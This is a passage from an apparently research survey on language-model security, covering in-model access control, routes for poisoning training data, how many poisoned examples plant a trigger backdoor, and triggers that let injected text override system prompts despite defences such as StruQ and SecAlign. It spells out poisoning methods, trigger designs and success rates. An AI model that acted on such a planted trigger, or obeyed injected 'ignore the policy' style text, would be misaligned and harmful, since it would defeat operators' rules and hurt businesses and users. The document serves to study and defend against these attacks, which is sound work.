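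Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained models to decide whether a user's role permitted a request, using invented companies with 20 roles each. One dataset assigned general questions to roles by similarity of topic, and the other contained workplace questions written by a language model. The best classifier on the first dataset was right 90.0% of the time, but it permitted 18.9% of unauthorized requests and refused 4.7% of authorized ones. On the second, the best classifier was right 89.3% of the time, permitting 25.2% of unauthorized requests and refusing 2.0% of authorized ones. Models that wrote the answer directly, without a separate yes-or-no decision, were generally less accurate.

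The published figures are also consistent only if the accuracy excludes 200 of the 1,000 test requests, including 100 with deliberately malformed role names such as "one.two". The two best classifiers refused only 49% and 32% of the malformed cases. Users could not edit the role label in this design, so a malformed name would more likely come from a software fault than from an attack. Users could still lie in their messages. When they falsely claimed to be the chief executive or told the model to ignore the policy, a Llama model refused about 70% of the requests, or 87% after training on similar attempts. The first dataset may make models look worse than they would be at a real company, because its rules are partly arbitrary. In one example, a marketing associate may learn which train is the world's fastest, but the head of human resources may not. Almheiri and colleagues note that their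 method cannot add or change roles after training.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, got much lower leakage by adjusting the model's internal state while it writes. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. Permit replaces h with

h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z), where z = Rh.

R selects a small set of directions in which h varies with the user's permissions. Permit learns a separate W and b for each permission level. These determine the correction along those directions, and α sets its strength. Permit leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

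Sun and colleagues tested this on a collection of about 16,000 hospital documents, with four roles and four permission levels for each. With the rules written in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B disclosed restricted information in 9.0% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 42.2%. The better version of Permit cut these rates to 0.0% and 2.5%. Sun and colleagues do not report wrongful refusals separately, but with Permit the models' answers contained 81% and 78% of the facts that users were entitled to, at least as many as the same models gave without restrictions. The lower leakage therefore does not seem to come from refusing more. When users falsely claimed higher privileges, Llama's leakage rate was 1.0% with Permit and 14.0% with the rules in the prompt.

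The application sets the permission level that Permit uses, so a typed phrase cannot select a higher one. The phrase might still affect the rest of the model enough to defeat Permit's correction, and Sun and colleagues did not test a backdoored model. They offer no formal guarantee and present Permit as an addition to existing access control.

Most of these models are small, and newer ones do better, though unevenly. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, GPT 5.4 scored 100% in a category called capability authorization, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% and Kimi K2.5 scored 66.7%. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested whether agents would choose tools that their instructions prohibited. Even with an explicit list of permitted tools, three models broke the rule in 4% to 37% of adversarial scenarios. The more capable models did not reliably follow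 the rule more often, and even a perfect score on such tests would not rule out a backdoor.

### Knowledge stored in the weights

These systems check permissions inside the model for a good reason. An external program can refuse to open a patient's file, but it cannot restrict access to what the model learned about medicine in training, because that knowledge is spread across the model's parameters, or weights, and not stored in a separate record.

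Liu and colleagues considered two ways around this. An operator could run one model for professionals and another for the public, but would have to train and maintain both. Or the operator could run a single model and filter its answers. They argue that the single model might mix privileged and public knowledge in every answer, so the filter would have to withhold every answer from ordinary users, even when public knowledge alone would have been enough. Saha and colleagues add that filters often rely on weaker models, which unusual wording can fool.

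The argument is strongest for broad expertise that a model learned in pretraining. Even then, an operator can run separate models, though this is expensive, and use ordinary code to send each logged-in user to the right one. Separate models work best when the restricted knowledge came from later fine-tuning that the public model never received. If both models learned it in pretraining, the public one still has to refuse requests for it, and a jailbreak or a planted phrase may overcome the refusal.

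The argument is much weaker for an organization's own records, because the organization chooses whether to put them in the weights. Liu and colleagues had to train facts about invented authors into their models before they could lock those facts. A company could instead keep such facts in a database and use ordinary code to check the user's rights before fetching them, so that no phrase the user types could make the model reveal a record it has never received.

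The argument does not apply to actions, because the shop's code can check the customer's limit before it pays a refund. Klisura and colleagues' experiment shows that code can also check permissions for many database queries, since the program that supplied their correct answers already applied the policy.

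## How poisoned text gets into training data and how much is needed

An operator who trains a model to respond to a key, as in SudoLM, chooses the training examples, but an attacker usually has to get text into data that somebody else collects, without knowing what else the data contains or how the developer will clean it. The attack can work only if the text gets into the training data and the model learns from it. Researchers have tested whether models learn from poisoned text far more thoroughly than whether attackers can get it into the data.

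### Five entry points

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | Ability to put text on pages that crawlers copy | Almost anyone |
| Shared fine-tuning sets | Ability to add or edit example conversations | Contractors, dataset maintainers, volunteer contributors, the operator's staff |
| Human preference ratings | Ability to judge answers to prompts that contain the phrase | Paid raters, and users if the developer trains on their feedback |
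| Recorded agent sessions | Influence over what the agent reads and does in a session the developer keeps | Users, owners of sites the agent visits, staff who select the sessions |
| Downloaded models | Ability to publish a model or an add-on for one | Anyone with an account on a model-sharing site |

The simplest poisoned example has two parts, the phrase and the behaviour that follows it. Someone who writes a web page controls both. If the online shop fine-tunes its assistant on past support chats, a customer can put a phrase into those chats but can't write the reply that approves a £900 refund. A dishonest support worker or a contractor hired to produce example conversations could write that reply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and that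 an attacker could become one. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of web poisoning.

Raters can influence training without writing any answers, and researchers have used ratings to plant phrases that make a model stop refusing requests. Poisoning recorded agent sessions is probably harder for an outsider, who would have to get the agent to misbehave while the phrase was present, for instance through prompt injection. The session would then have to pass whatever test the developer uses to pick good examples. None of the experiments described here measured how often both happen.

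The publisher of a tampered download controls all of the training and can also edit the parameters directly, so this differs from data poisoning, where an attacker slips text into another party's data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a malicious publisher, who can poison all of the data, with an outsider, who has to keep the share of poison low to avoid alerting the developer, typically to 5% or less in experiments. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, point out that anyone can upload a model to a public site, where others choose it mainly on its test scores. The same applies to adapters, small files of extra parameters that change how an existing model behaves. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the backdoor in a malicious adapter remains even after people merge it with harmless ones. For the shop, the result is the same as data poisoning,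 but vetting its own training examples wouldn't help.

The entry points also differ in how precisely an attacker can target a particular shop. Text on the web may reach several developers at once, but the attacker has to guess which model the shop will use and how its refund tool will work, whereas a contractor who writes the shop's own training examples knows both.

### Planting text on the web

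*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that outsiders could poison training data. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents afresh. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and change what later downloaders receive. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 400 million captioned images, at about $60 for some 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could edit up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which Souly and colleagues equate to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

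These attacks rely on sources that the attacker can identify in advance, whereas most pretraining text comes from general crawls of the web. They also leave open whether the planted text would survive the cleaning that follows a crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, addressed both points by following planted comments through the preparation of a dataset. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of these pages they replaced the comments with their own, about 37 words long on average. They then processed the copies with the software used for Dolma 3, a later version of Dolma. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still had them passed the filters for format,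 language and quality. For a page drawn at random from the crawl,

P(included) = P(has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

By comparison, all of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents are enough for a simple backdoor. If about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries end up in the dataset, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many in. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

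The attack may take less work than the page count suggests, because most of those 190,000 pages have no comment section, and an attacker who skipped them would post only about 6,300 comments. It may also be harder, because only about 23% of the pages with comment sections accepted comments from people without an account, and the estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam filters on the sites' servers. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming them, and they tested one open pipeline. Companies that keep their methods private may crawl different pages and filter them differently.

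Placing text in advertisements does not get it into the archive, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on 300 documents meant to make a model answer harmful requests after a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of them but the trigger in only 6.7%. Their trigger was a meaningless string, and one made of ordinary words would probably survive more often, since plain claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents.

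Graf and colleagues also trained models on such claims. With 0.001% of the training text poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's brand in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the figures fell to 53.6% and 51.3%. These claims had no trigger, so the experiment shows that comment-sized text can influence a model but not that it can plant a backdoor. At about 50 tokens per comment, the poisoned text was also equivalent to roughly 10,000 comments, far more than 250.

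### Why a rare phrase is easy to learn

If the same gibberish or the same kind of answer always follows a phrase in the training text, the phrase becomes a useful clue to what comes next. What might prevent the model from learning the link is text in which the phrase appears and something else follows. Let p be the number of training documents in which the attacker's behaviour follows the phrase, and c the number in which the phrase appears and ordinary text follows. The share of the evidence that supports the link is

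p / (p + c).

Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents containing a trigger phrase. If no other document contains the phrase, 100% of the documents with it are poisoned, whether the rest of the dataset has a million documents or a billion. If the phrase is "please help" and appears in a million ordinary documents, the poisoned share is 0.025%, and the model will mostly predict ordinary text after the phrase. Adding more web text lowers the poisoned share of the whole dataset, but it weakens the link between the phrase and the attacker's intended output only if the added text contains the phrase.

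This is a simplification, because a model doesn't store such a tally and can also respond to similar phrases. Even a share of 100% is not enough by itself, because each document changes the parameters only slightly. The training data must contain enough examples of the link for the model to learn it, and researchers ran the experiments to find out how many are needed.

### Souly and colleagues' 250 documents

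Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption the attack becomes less practical as models grow. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

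The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. After training, they gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared its outputs. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 indicated visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

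The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model (260 billion tokens) and 0.0035% for the smallest. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's data would have had to plant 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' study, so 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 documents.

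To check that the result was not limited to gibberish, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn to connect the trigger with the switch, though they did not test this directly.

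They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried. They fitted a formula to these results,

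attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β the number that are poisoned. According to the formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned ones needed for 80% success by only about 17%. It describes one set of experiments, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well. The required number also depends on the developer's settings. When they changed how far each example moves the parameters, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90.

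The main limitation is that Souly and colleagues trained their models to produce random tokens, which requires no skill. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure the effect without further training. Issuing a refund that breaks the shop's rules requires the model to recognise a request, choose a tool and fill in its arguments correctly. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Their largest model was also much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

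### Whether larger models are easier to poison

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that fine-tuning attacks need little data. According to Souly and colleagues, as few as 100 poisoned examples in that study made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Model size had a mixed effect across the three models tested, the largest of which had 11 billion parameters.

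Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, each on 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were poisoned. Larger models more readily learned to answer harmful requests and to express a political bias, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data. Larger models also tended to learn a backdoor more readily, inserting a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, but this trend was not significant (p = 0.129). The backdoor was the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger, so it is the closest to a trigger phrase. Google's Gemma 2 models were an exception to the overall trend, as the larger versions were apparently harder to poison.

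Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset at 5,000 examples throughout, so the number and percentage of poisoned examples always rose together, and their results can't show which one matters. Souly and colleagues varied the two separately and found no increase in the number of poisoned examples needed as models grew. Neither study gives evidence that training a bigger model on more text is enough to protect a developer from poisoning.

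### Count or percentage

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result, that the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. They told one model to write short answers to everyday questions while feeling warmly towards a target, such as Catholicism. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to praise it, then fine-tuned another model on the rest. The second model began to name Catholicism when asked questions such as what its favourite religion was. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which had twice as many poisoned examples but the same 40% share.

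The most likely explanation is that this behaviour had no trigger. The model was supposed to favour Catholicism all the time, so every clean example showed it how to answer without that preference. In the formula above, c then includes all the clean examples, and p / (p + c) is the percentage of examples that are poisoned. With a rare trigger, c stays near zero however much clean data the developer adds, so the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their percentage. Draganov and colleagues also made a version in which references to Ronald Reagan triggered the preference for Catholicism. They trained it on 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples but didn't report varying the proportion, so their results don't test this explanation.

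Filters found less than 6% of the poisoned examples in Draganov and colleagues' attack, even when the researchers told the filtering model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. The same kind of filter caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset that used an odd trigger word. A quick inspection of a fine-tuning set may therefore stop crude poisoning but not a more careful attacker.

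Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026), a model instructed to answer in German produced 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user named Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, it answered in German for 72.0% of prompts containing the name Michael and for none of the others.

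A simple equation shows why this can happen. Suppose the model's tendency to use German depends partly on the task of listing numbers, with weight a, and partly on the name, with weight b. The poisoned examples always contain both, so they establish only that a + b = 1. If most of the weight is on the task, the model responds normally when Michael asks for a story. Clean examples include lists for other users that aren't in German, which gives a = 0 and therefore b = 1. Clarke and colleagues offer a fuller version of this as a possible explanation. They saw the strongest effect when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and adding unrelated conversations weakened the backdoor.

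This helps to interpret the studies that found the number of poisoned examples decisive. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, they matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. Their data therefore already included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a trial model on it alone could miss a backdoor that appears only when the batch is combined with similar clean data.

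Pallakonda and colleagues came closest to testing the question on a tool call. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones each time. The trigger was a year in the system date, and the behaviour was an additional tool call that sent out the user's credentials. They counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that rate, even when poison made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. False triggers were less common when the poisoned conversations did not outnumber the clean ones. In those runs, 31 of 36 installed backdoors had a false trigger rate of 2% or less, compared with 7 of 27 in the other runs.

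| Study | Behaviour | Trigger | Range of clean data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | Rare string | More than 20-fold | Count decides |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Answers in German | Rare phrase | 100-fold | Count decides |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Extra tool call | Year in the system date | Fourfold | Count decides |
| Draganov and colleagues | Liking for Catholicism | None | Twofold | Percentage decides |
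| Clarke and colleagues | Answers in German | A common first name | None to 100,000 examples | Similar clean data strengthens it |

The results with triggers are the relevant ones for a secret phrase that unlocks refunds, and they suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The evidence is strongest for simple behaviours. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, which is a much weaker test than a hundredfold increase.

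### How much a forbidden refund might take

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Between 50 and 90 examples taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, while teaching a different model to make a hidden tool call reliably took about 1,000. The two experiments also used different training settings, so the target behaviour may not explain the whole difference. Hu and colleagues found that when poisoned text made up 0.01% or less of the pretraining data, a rare string produced the attacker's command on at most 1.4% of prompts.

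Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on 100,000 past chats, and a support worker wants a phrase to unlock £900 refunds. If that takes 1,000 examples, the worker needs to corrupt only 1% of the chats. But if each example recorded an actual payment, the shop would have lost £900,000 before the attack began, and its accountants would surely have noticed. A contractor who writes invented conversations for training could include the same 1,000 refunds without the shop paying any of them.

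A less reliable backdoor might take fewer poisoned examples and still be enough for a customer who can keep trying. Near Pallakonda and colleagues' 90% threshold, four training runs that differed only in their random starting point had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Even at 23%, a customer would have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

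## Phrases that change which instructions the model obeys

The shop's assistant may refuse a request because its developer trained it to refuse such requests from anyone, or because the shop's system prompt forbids it. Most experiments with planted phrases have targeted trained refusals. Fewer have tried to override a rule in the system prompt, although a customer who wants a £900 refund would need something closer to that.

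### Refusals lifted through preference ratings

On Unix computers, putting "sudo" in front of a command runs it with an administrator's rights. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used "SUDO" as a trigger meant to make a model comply with harmful requests of every kind.

Rando and Tramèr's attacker is one of the people a developer pays to rate a model's answers. A rater normally writes a prompt, receives two answers and marks the less harmful one as better. The attacker ends harmful prompts with the trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this with about 42,500 ratings published by the AI developer Anthropic. In a chosen share of the ratings, they added the trigger to the prompt and switched which answer was marked as better.

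The ratings reach the chat model indirectly. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. It gives each answer x to a prompt p a score r(p, x), and for each rated pair the training reduces

L = −log σ( r(p, preferred) − r(p, rejected) ),

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. L falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Honest ratings teach the reward model to score harmless answers higher. The poisoned ratings teach it the opposite for prompts that contain the trigger.

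The chat model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning method called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. If harmful answers score higher than harmless ones after "SUDO", the chat model can learn to give them.

The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the harmless answer higher.

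| Ratings poisoned | Reward model accuracy, no trigger | Reward model accuracy, with trigger | Backdoor in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% (about 425) | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% (about 1,280) | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 5% (about 2,130) | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% (about 4,250) | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

Poisoning only 212 ratings, or 0.5%, lowered the reward model's accuracy with the trigger to 42.5%. Its accuracy would have been about 26% if it had reversed all its usual judgements, and with 5% of the ratings poisoned, it reversed almost all of them. Its accuracy without the trigger didn't fall.

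The chat model needed about ten times as much poisoned data as the reward model, probably because the attacker has less control over reinforcement learning. The poisoned ratings already contain harmful answers, but in reinforcement learning the attacker supplies only the prompts, and the chat model has to write a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it. If it did so for 1% of the poisoned prompts, 212 prompts would produce about two harmful answers to reinforce, and 2,130 would produce about 21.

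Rando and Tramèr found that adding more poisoned data made the reward model prefer harmful answers by a wider margin. A narrow margin may be too weak to change the chat model's behaviour, because PPO penalises the chat model for moving away from its starting point. They also suggest that the training method tolerates some false ratings because honest raters often disagree.

With 3% of the ratings poisoned, a second pass of reinforcement learning was enough to install the backdoor. It was still weaker than the backdoor from a single pass at 5%, even though the model had trained on more poisoned prompts (about 2,550, compared with 2,130). Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that the percentage of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. But half of the 2,550 were repeats, which may teach a model less than new prompts do. An attack limited to prompts about murder also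 worked at 3%, though it generalized poorly to other subjects.

The attack depends on the developer reusing the rated prompts for reinforcement learning. New prompts would not contain the trigger, so the chat model would have little opportunity to learn what it does. Rando and Tramèr used a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers to 224 test prompts were. They did not report an attack success rate, so their results don't show what share of requests the trigger would unlock. They confirmed that adding "SUDO" to prompts had no effect on a model trained on honest ratings, so the word was not already a jailbreak.

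### Later attacks on preference training and reinforcement learning

These results date from 2023, and later work suggests that an attacker may need less than 5%. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports a minimum of 4% for PPO, but harmful behaviour with as little as 0.5% under direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used for SudoLM. DPO trains the chat model directly on the rated pairs, without a separate reward model, so training can make a harmful answer more likely without the model first generating one.

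Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, retested "SUDO" on newer models, poisoning only violent requests. With 1% of the ratings poisoned and PPO training, Gemma 2B gave harmful answers to 62.5% of violent requests containing the trigger, and Llama 3.2 3B to 62.3%. The narrower range of requests may explain part of the difference from the 2023 result, since the murder-only attack had also needed less poison. Without the trigger, the models still gave harmful answers to 22.7% and 24.1% of normal inputs, far above the near-zero false trigger rate an attacker wants.

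Some of these backdoors also responded to text other than their trigger. Dutta and colleagues planted the trigger "SUDO" in Llama 3.1 8B through direct preference optimization, again with 1% poisoned data. The model then complied with 71.0% of violent requests when the trigger was present, and with 47.8% when unrelated angry remarks were used instead. The poisoning may have weakened the model's refusals more generally, or angry requests may simply have been harder for the model to refuse.

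Dutta and colleagues' own attack uses anger as the trigger. It unlocked 71.7% of violent requests when they were accompanied by angry remarks the model had not seen in training. In another test, they sent up to three angry messages after the model refused, which produced a harmful answer 75% of the time. For anyone selling access, anger has the same drawback as other natural triggers, because ordinary users, such as customers angry about missing parcels, can activate it by accident.

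An attacker can also poison reinforcement learning without corrupting any ratings. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science or coding tasks that a program scored. Each poisoned prompt combined a checkable problem with a harmful request, so that a model that refused the request also lost the reward for the problem. The program checked only the answer to the problem, so its scores were correct throughout.

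Guo and colleagues tested five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. After poisoned training, the trigger produced harmful answers to between 60.5% and 76.3% of harmful requests, compared with between 10.7% and 25.8% after clean training. Guo and colleagues conclude that 200 examples are enough whatever the size of the dataset, but their largest dataset was less than twice the size of their smallest. The trigger was a written rule rather than a single word, which would make it easier for an operator to spot in the logs.

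### Poisoned answers that contain nothing harmful

In all of these attacks, the developer's training directly rewards harmful answers. *The 'Sure' Trap* tests a backdoor that doesn't require the attacker to supply any harmful answers. The researchers took harmful requests that a model had refused, added a one-word trigger to each, and paired them with the answer "Sure". They paired an equal number of other harmful requests, without the trigger, with refusals, and filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary instructions. They then tried the trigger on new harmful requests that the model had also refused before this training.

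About 50 poisoned examples were enough to make two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, start nearly every answer to a triggered request with "Sure", whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 10,000. In 60% to 80% of cases the models went on to provide the harmful material, although no training answer had contained any. Without the trigger, the smaller model provided harmful material for less than 15% of requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo also answered "Sure" to almost every triggered request, but wrote nothing after it.

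Since nearly every triggered answer began with "Sure", the attack success rate is approximately

P(harmful answer | trigger) ≈ P("Sure" | trigger) × P(harmful answer | trigger, "Sure").

At its best, the attack made both Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo agree to almost every request. After agreeing, Llama carried out the request about 80% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never did. The poison determined how often every model agreed, but whether a model then carried out the request depended on what it tended to write after agreeing.

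The researchers suggest that "Sure" works like a switch that makes the model compliant. A simpler explanation is that "Sure" usually comes before the requested help in ordinary conversations, so help is also the most likely continuation here. The researchers think GPT-3.5 Turbo stops after "Sure" because its safety training is stronger. The details of the fine-tuning could also explain the difference, for instance if only OpenAI's service trained the model to end its message after that word.

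This attack also casts doubt on Rando and Tramèr's conclusion that reinforcement learning made their backdoor general. They had found that "SUDO" did not work on new subjects when they fine-tuned models on poisoned conversations without reinforcement learning. *The 'Sure' Trap* used only fine-tuning, and its triggers worked on new requests. However, Rando and Tramèr started from models that had only been pretrained, while the later study used chat models that had already been trained to refuse.

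To catch the poisoned examples, a content filter would have to check each request together with its answer and detect that the answer agrees to something harmful. The answer "Sure" is harmless by itself, and harmful requests also appear in legitimate safety training data, where developers deliberately pair them with refusals. Checking for patterns across the dataset would also help, because 50 unrelated requests that all end in the same word and receive the same one-word answer are conspicuous. The researchers recommend checks of this kind but acknowledge that an attacker could evade some of them by using several triggers.

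In another version, the poisoned examples were harmless questions with the trigger and the answer "Sure". Even a filter that checks questions and answers together would find nothing harmful in them. This attack needed about 150 examples and was much weaker. The smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to roughly 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed near zero. Removing every harmful request from the data therefore reduces the danger but does not eliminate it.

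This method would be much cheaper for the dishonest support worker described earlier, who would have had to corrupt a thousand chats that each recorded a £900 payment. A chat in which a customer asks for a large refund and the assistant only says "Sure" costs the shop nothing. But the researchers tested whether a model would write harmful text, not whether it would follow "Sure" with a call to a refund tool. They also targeted refusals that were already part of the model, whereas the shop's limit is in the system prompt.

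### How models learn to rank instructions

The shop's refund limit depends on an order of priority that researchers call the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt ranks above the user's messages, which rank above text that the model retrieves, such as a web page or the result of a tool call. *IH-Benchmark* credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising this order in a 2024 paper. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only within the limits set by higher-ranking ones. A customer can ask the assistant to reply in French, because the shop's system prompt has no rule about languages, but cannot raise the refund limit. Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract the system prompt break the hierarchy if they make the model act against a higher-ranking instruction.

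Developers teach the hierarchy mainly by training models on conflicting instructions. StruQ uses markers to separate the instruction from the data, and trains the model to answer only the original instruction when a second one is hidden in the data. SecAlign, a later method, uses direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the answer to the original instruction over the answer to the hidden one. Other researchers label each piece of text inside the model with its source, or use reinforcement learning on tasks with conflicting instructions.

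Some attacks imitate authority through formatting. One sample in *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training frontier models to follow the instruction hierarchy, is formatted as a series of system instructions with very high priority numbers to extract a secret PIN from the real system message. A model that has learned the hierarchy well should ignore the sample, because labeling a message as a system instruction doesn't raise its rank.

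In practice, models often get the ranking wrong. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tasks that involved system prompts, user messages and tool results. The model was right 84.0% of the time when the instructions agreed and it reasoned before answering, but 26.6% of the time when they conflicted, or 33.3% with a reminder of the ranking. Training on conflicts between system prompts and user messages raised its accuracy on conflicting instructions to 38.7%, although none of the training examples included tool results. Larger and newer models do better, as the *IH-Benchmark* scores given earlier show. However, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that recent evaluations have found the ranking brittle in commercial models too.

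A planted phrase can interfere with the instruction hierarchy because the model learns both from training examples. Examples of conflicting instructions teach it to prioritize text in certain positions, while poisoned examples can teach it to give even higher priority to text next to a certain phrase. Both behaviors are stored in the model's parameters, and no separate rule determines which one the model follows.

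### A trigger that outranks the system prompt

In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the group that attacked face recognition) planted such a phrase and then tried to remove its effect with further training. They assumed an attacker who could add a few examples to a fine-tuning dataset but not control the training. The poisoned examples taught the model to follow any instruction enclosed in the trigger and ignore everything else. None of the enclosed instructions was harmful.

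The researchers poisoned 2% of 100,000 examples and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then tested five defences. Three only add text to the prompt. One repeats the original instruction after the data, one warns the model about attacks, and one tells it to ignore any instructions in the data. The other two, StruQ and SecAlign, each trained the poisoned model further on about 20,000 examples of conflicting instructions.

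In the main test, a document contained a hidden instruction to output the address of a phishing site. Without the trigger, the best ordinary injection succeeded at most 39.4% of the time after StruQ and at most 0.4% after SecAlign. With the trigger, the attack succeeded at least 96.4% of the time after either defence, and every time against the three prompt-based defences. When the hidden instruction was to output an advertisement, only SecAlign on Mistral 7B had any effect, cutting the success rate to 50%.

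Another test is closer to the shop's problem. The system prompt contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it, while the data contained a hidden instruction to give the password. The table shows how often the model revealed it.

| Model | Defence | Request without the trigger | Best ordinary injection | Request with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | StruQ | 7.7% | 18.3% | 73.6% |
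| Qwen2 7B | SecAlign | 6.7% | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 12.5% | 27.4% | 88.9% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 54.8% | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 26.9% | 32.2% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 6.7% | 11.5% | 59.1% |

The trigger let text at the bottom of the hierarchy override an explicit rule at the top, though less reliably than in the phishing test, where no rule forbade the output. In five of the six rows, adding the trigger to the request raised the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. The exception is Mistral after SecAlign, which revealed the password more than half the time even without the trigger, so adding it raised the rate by less than nine points.

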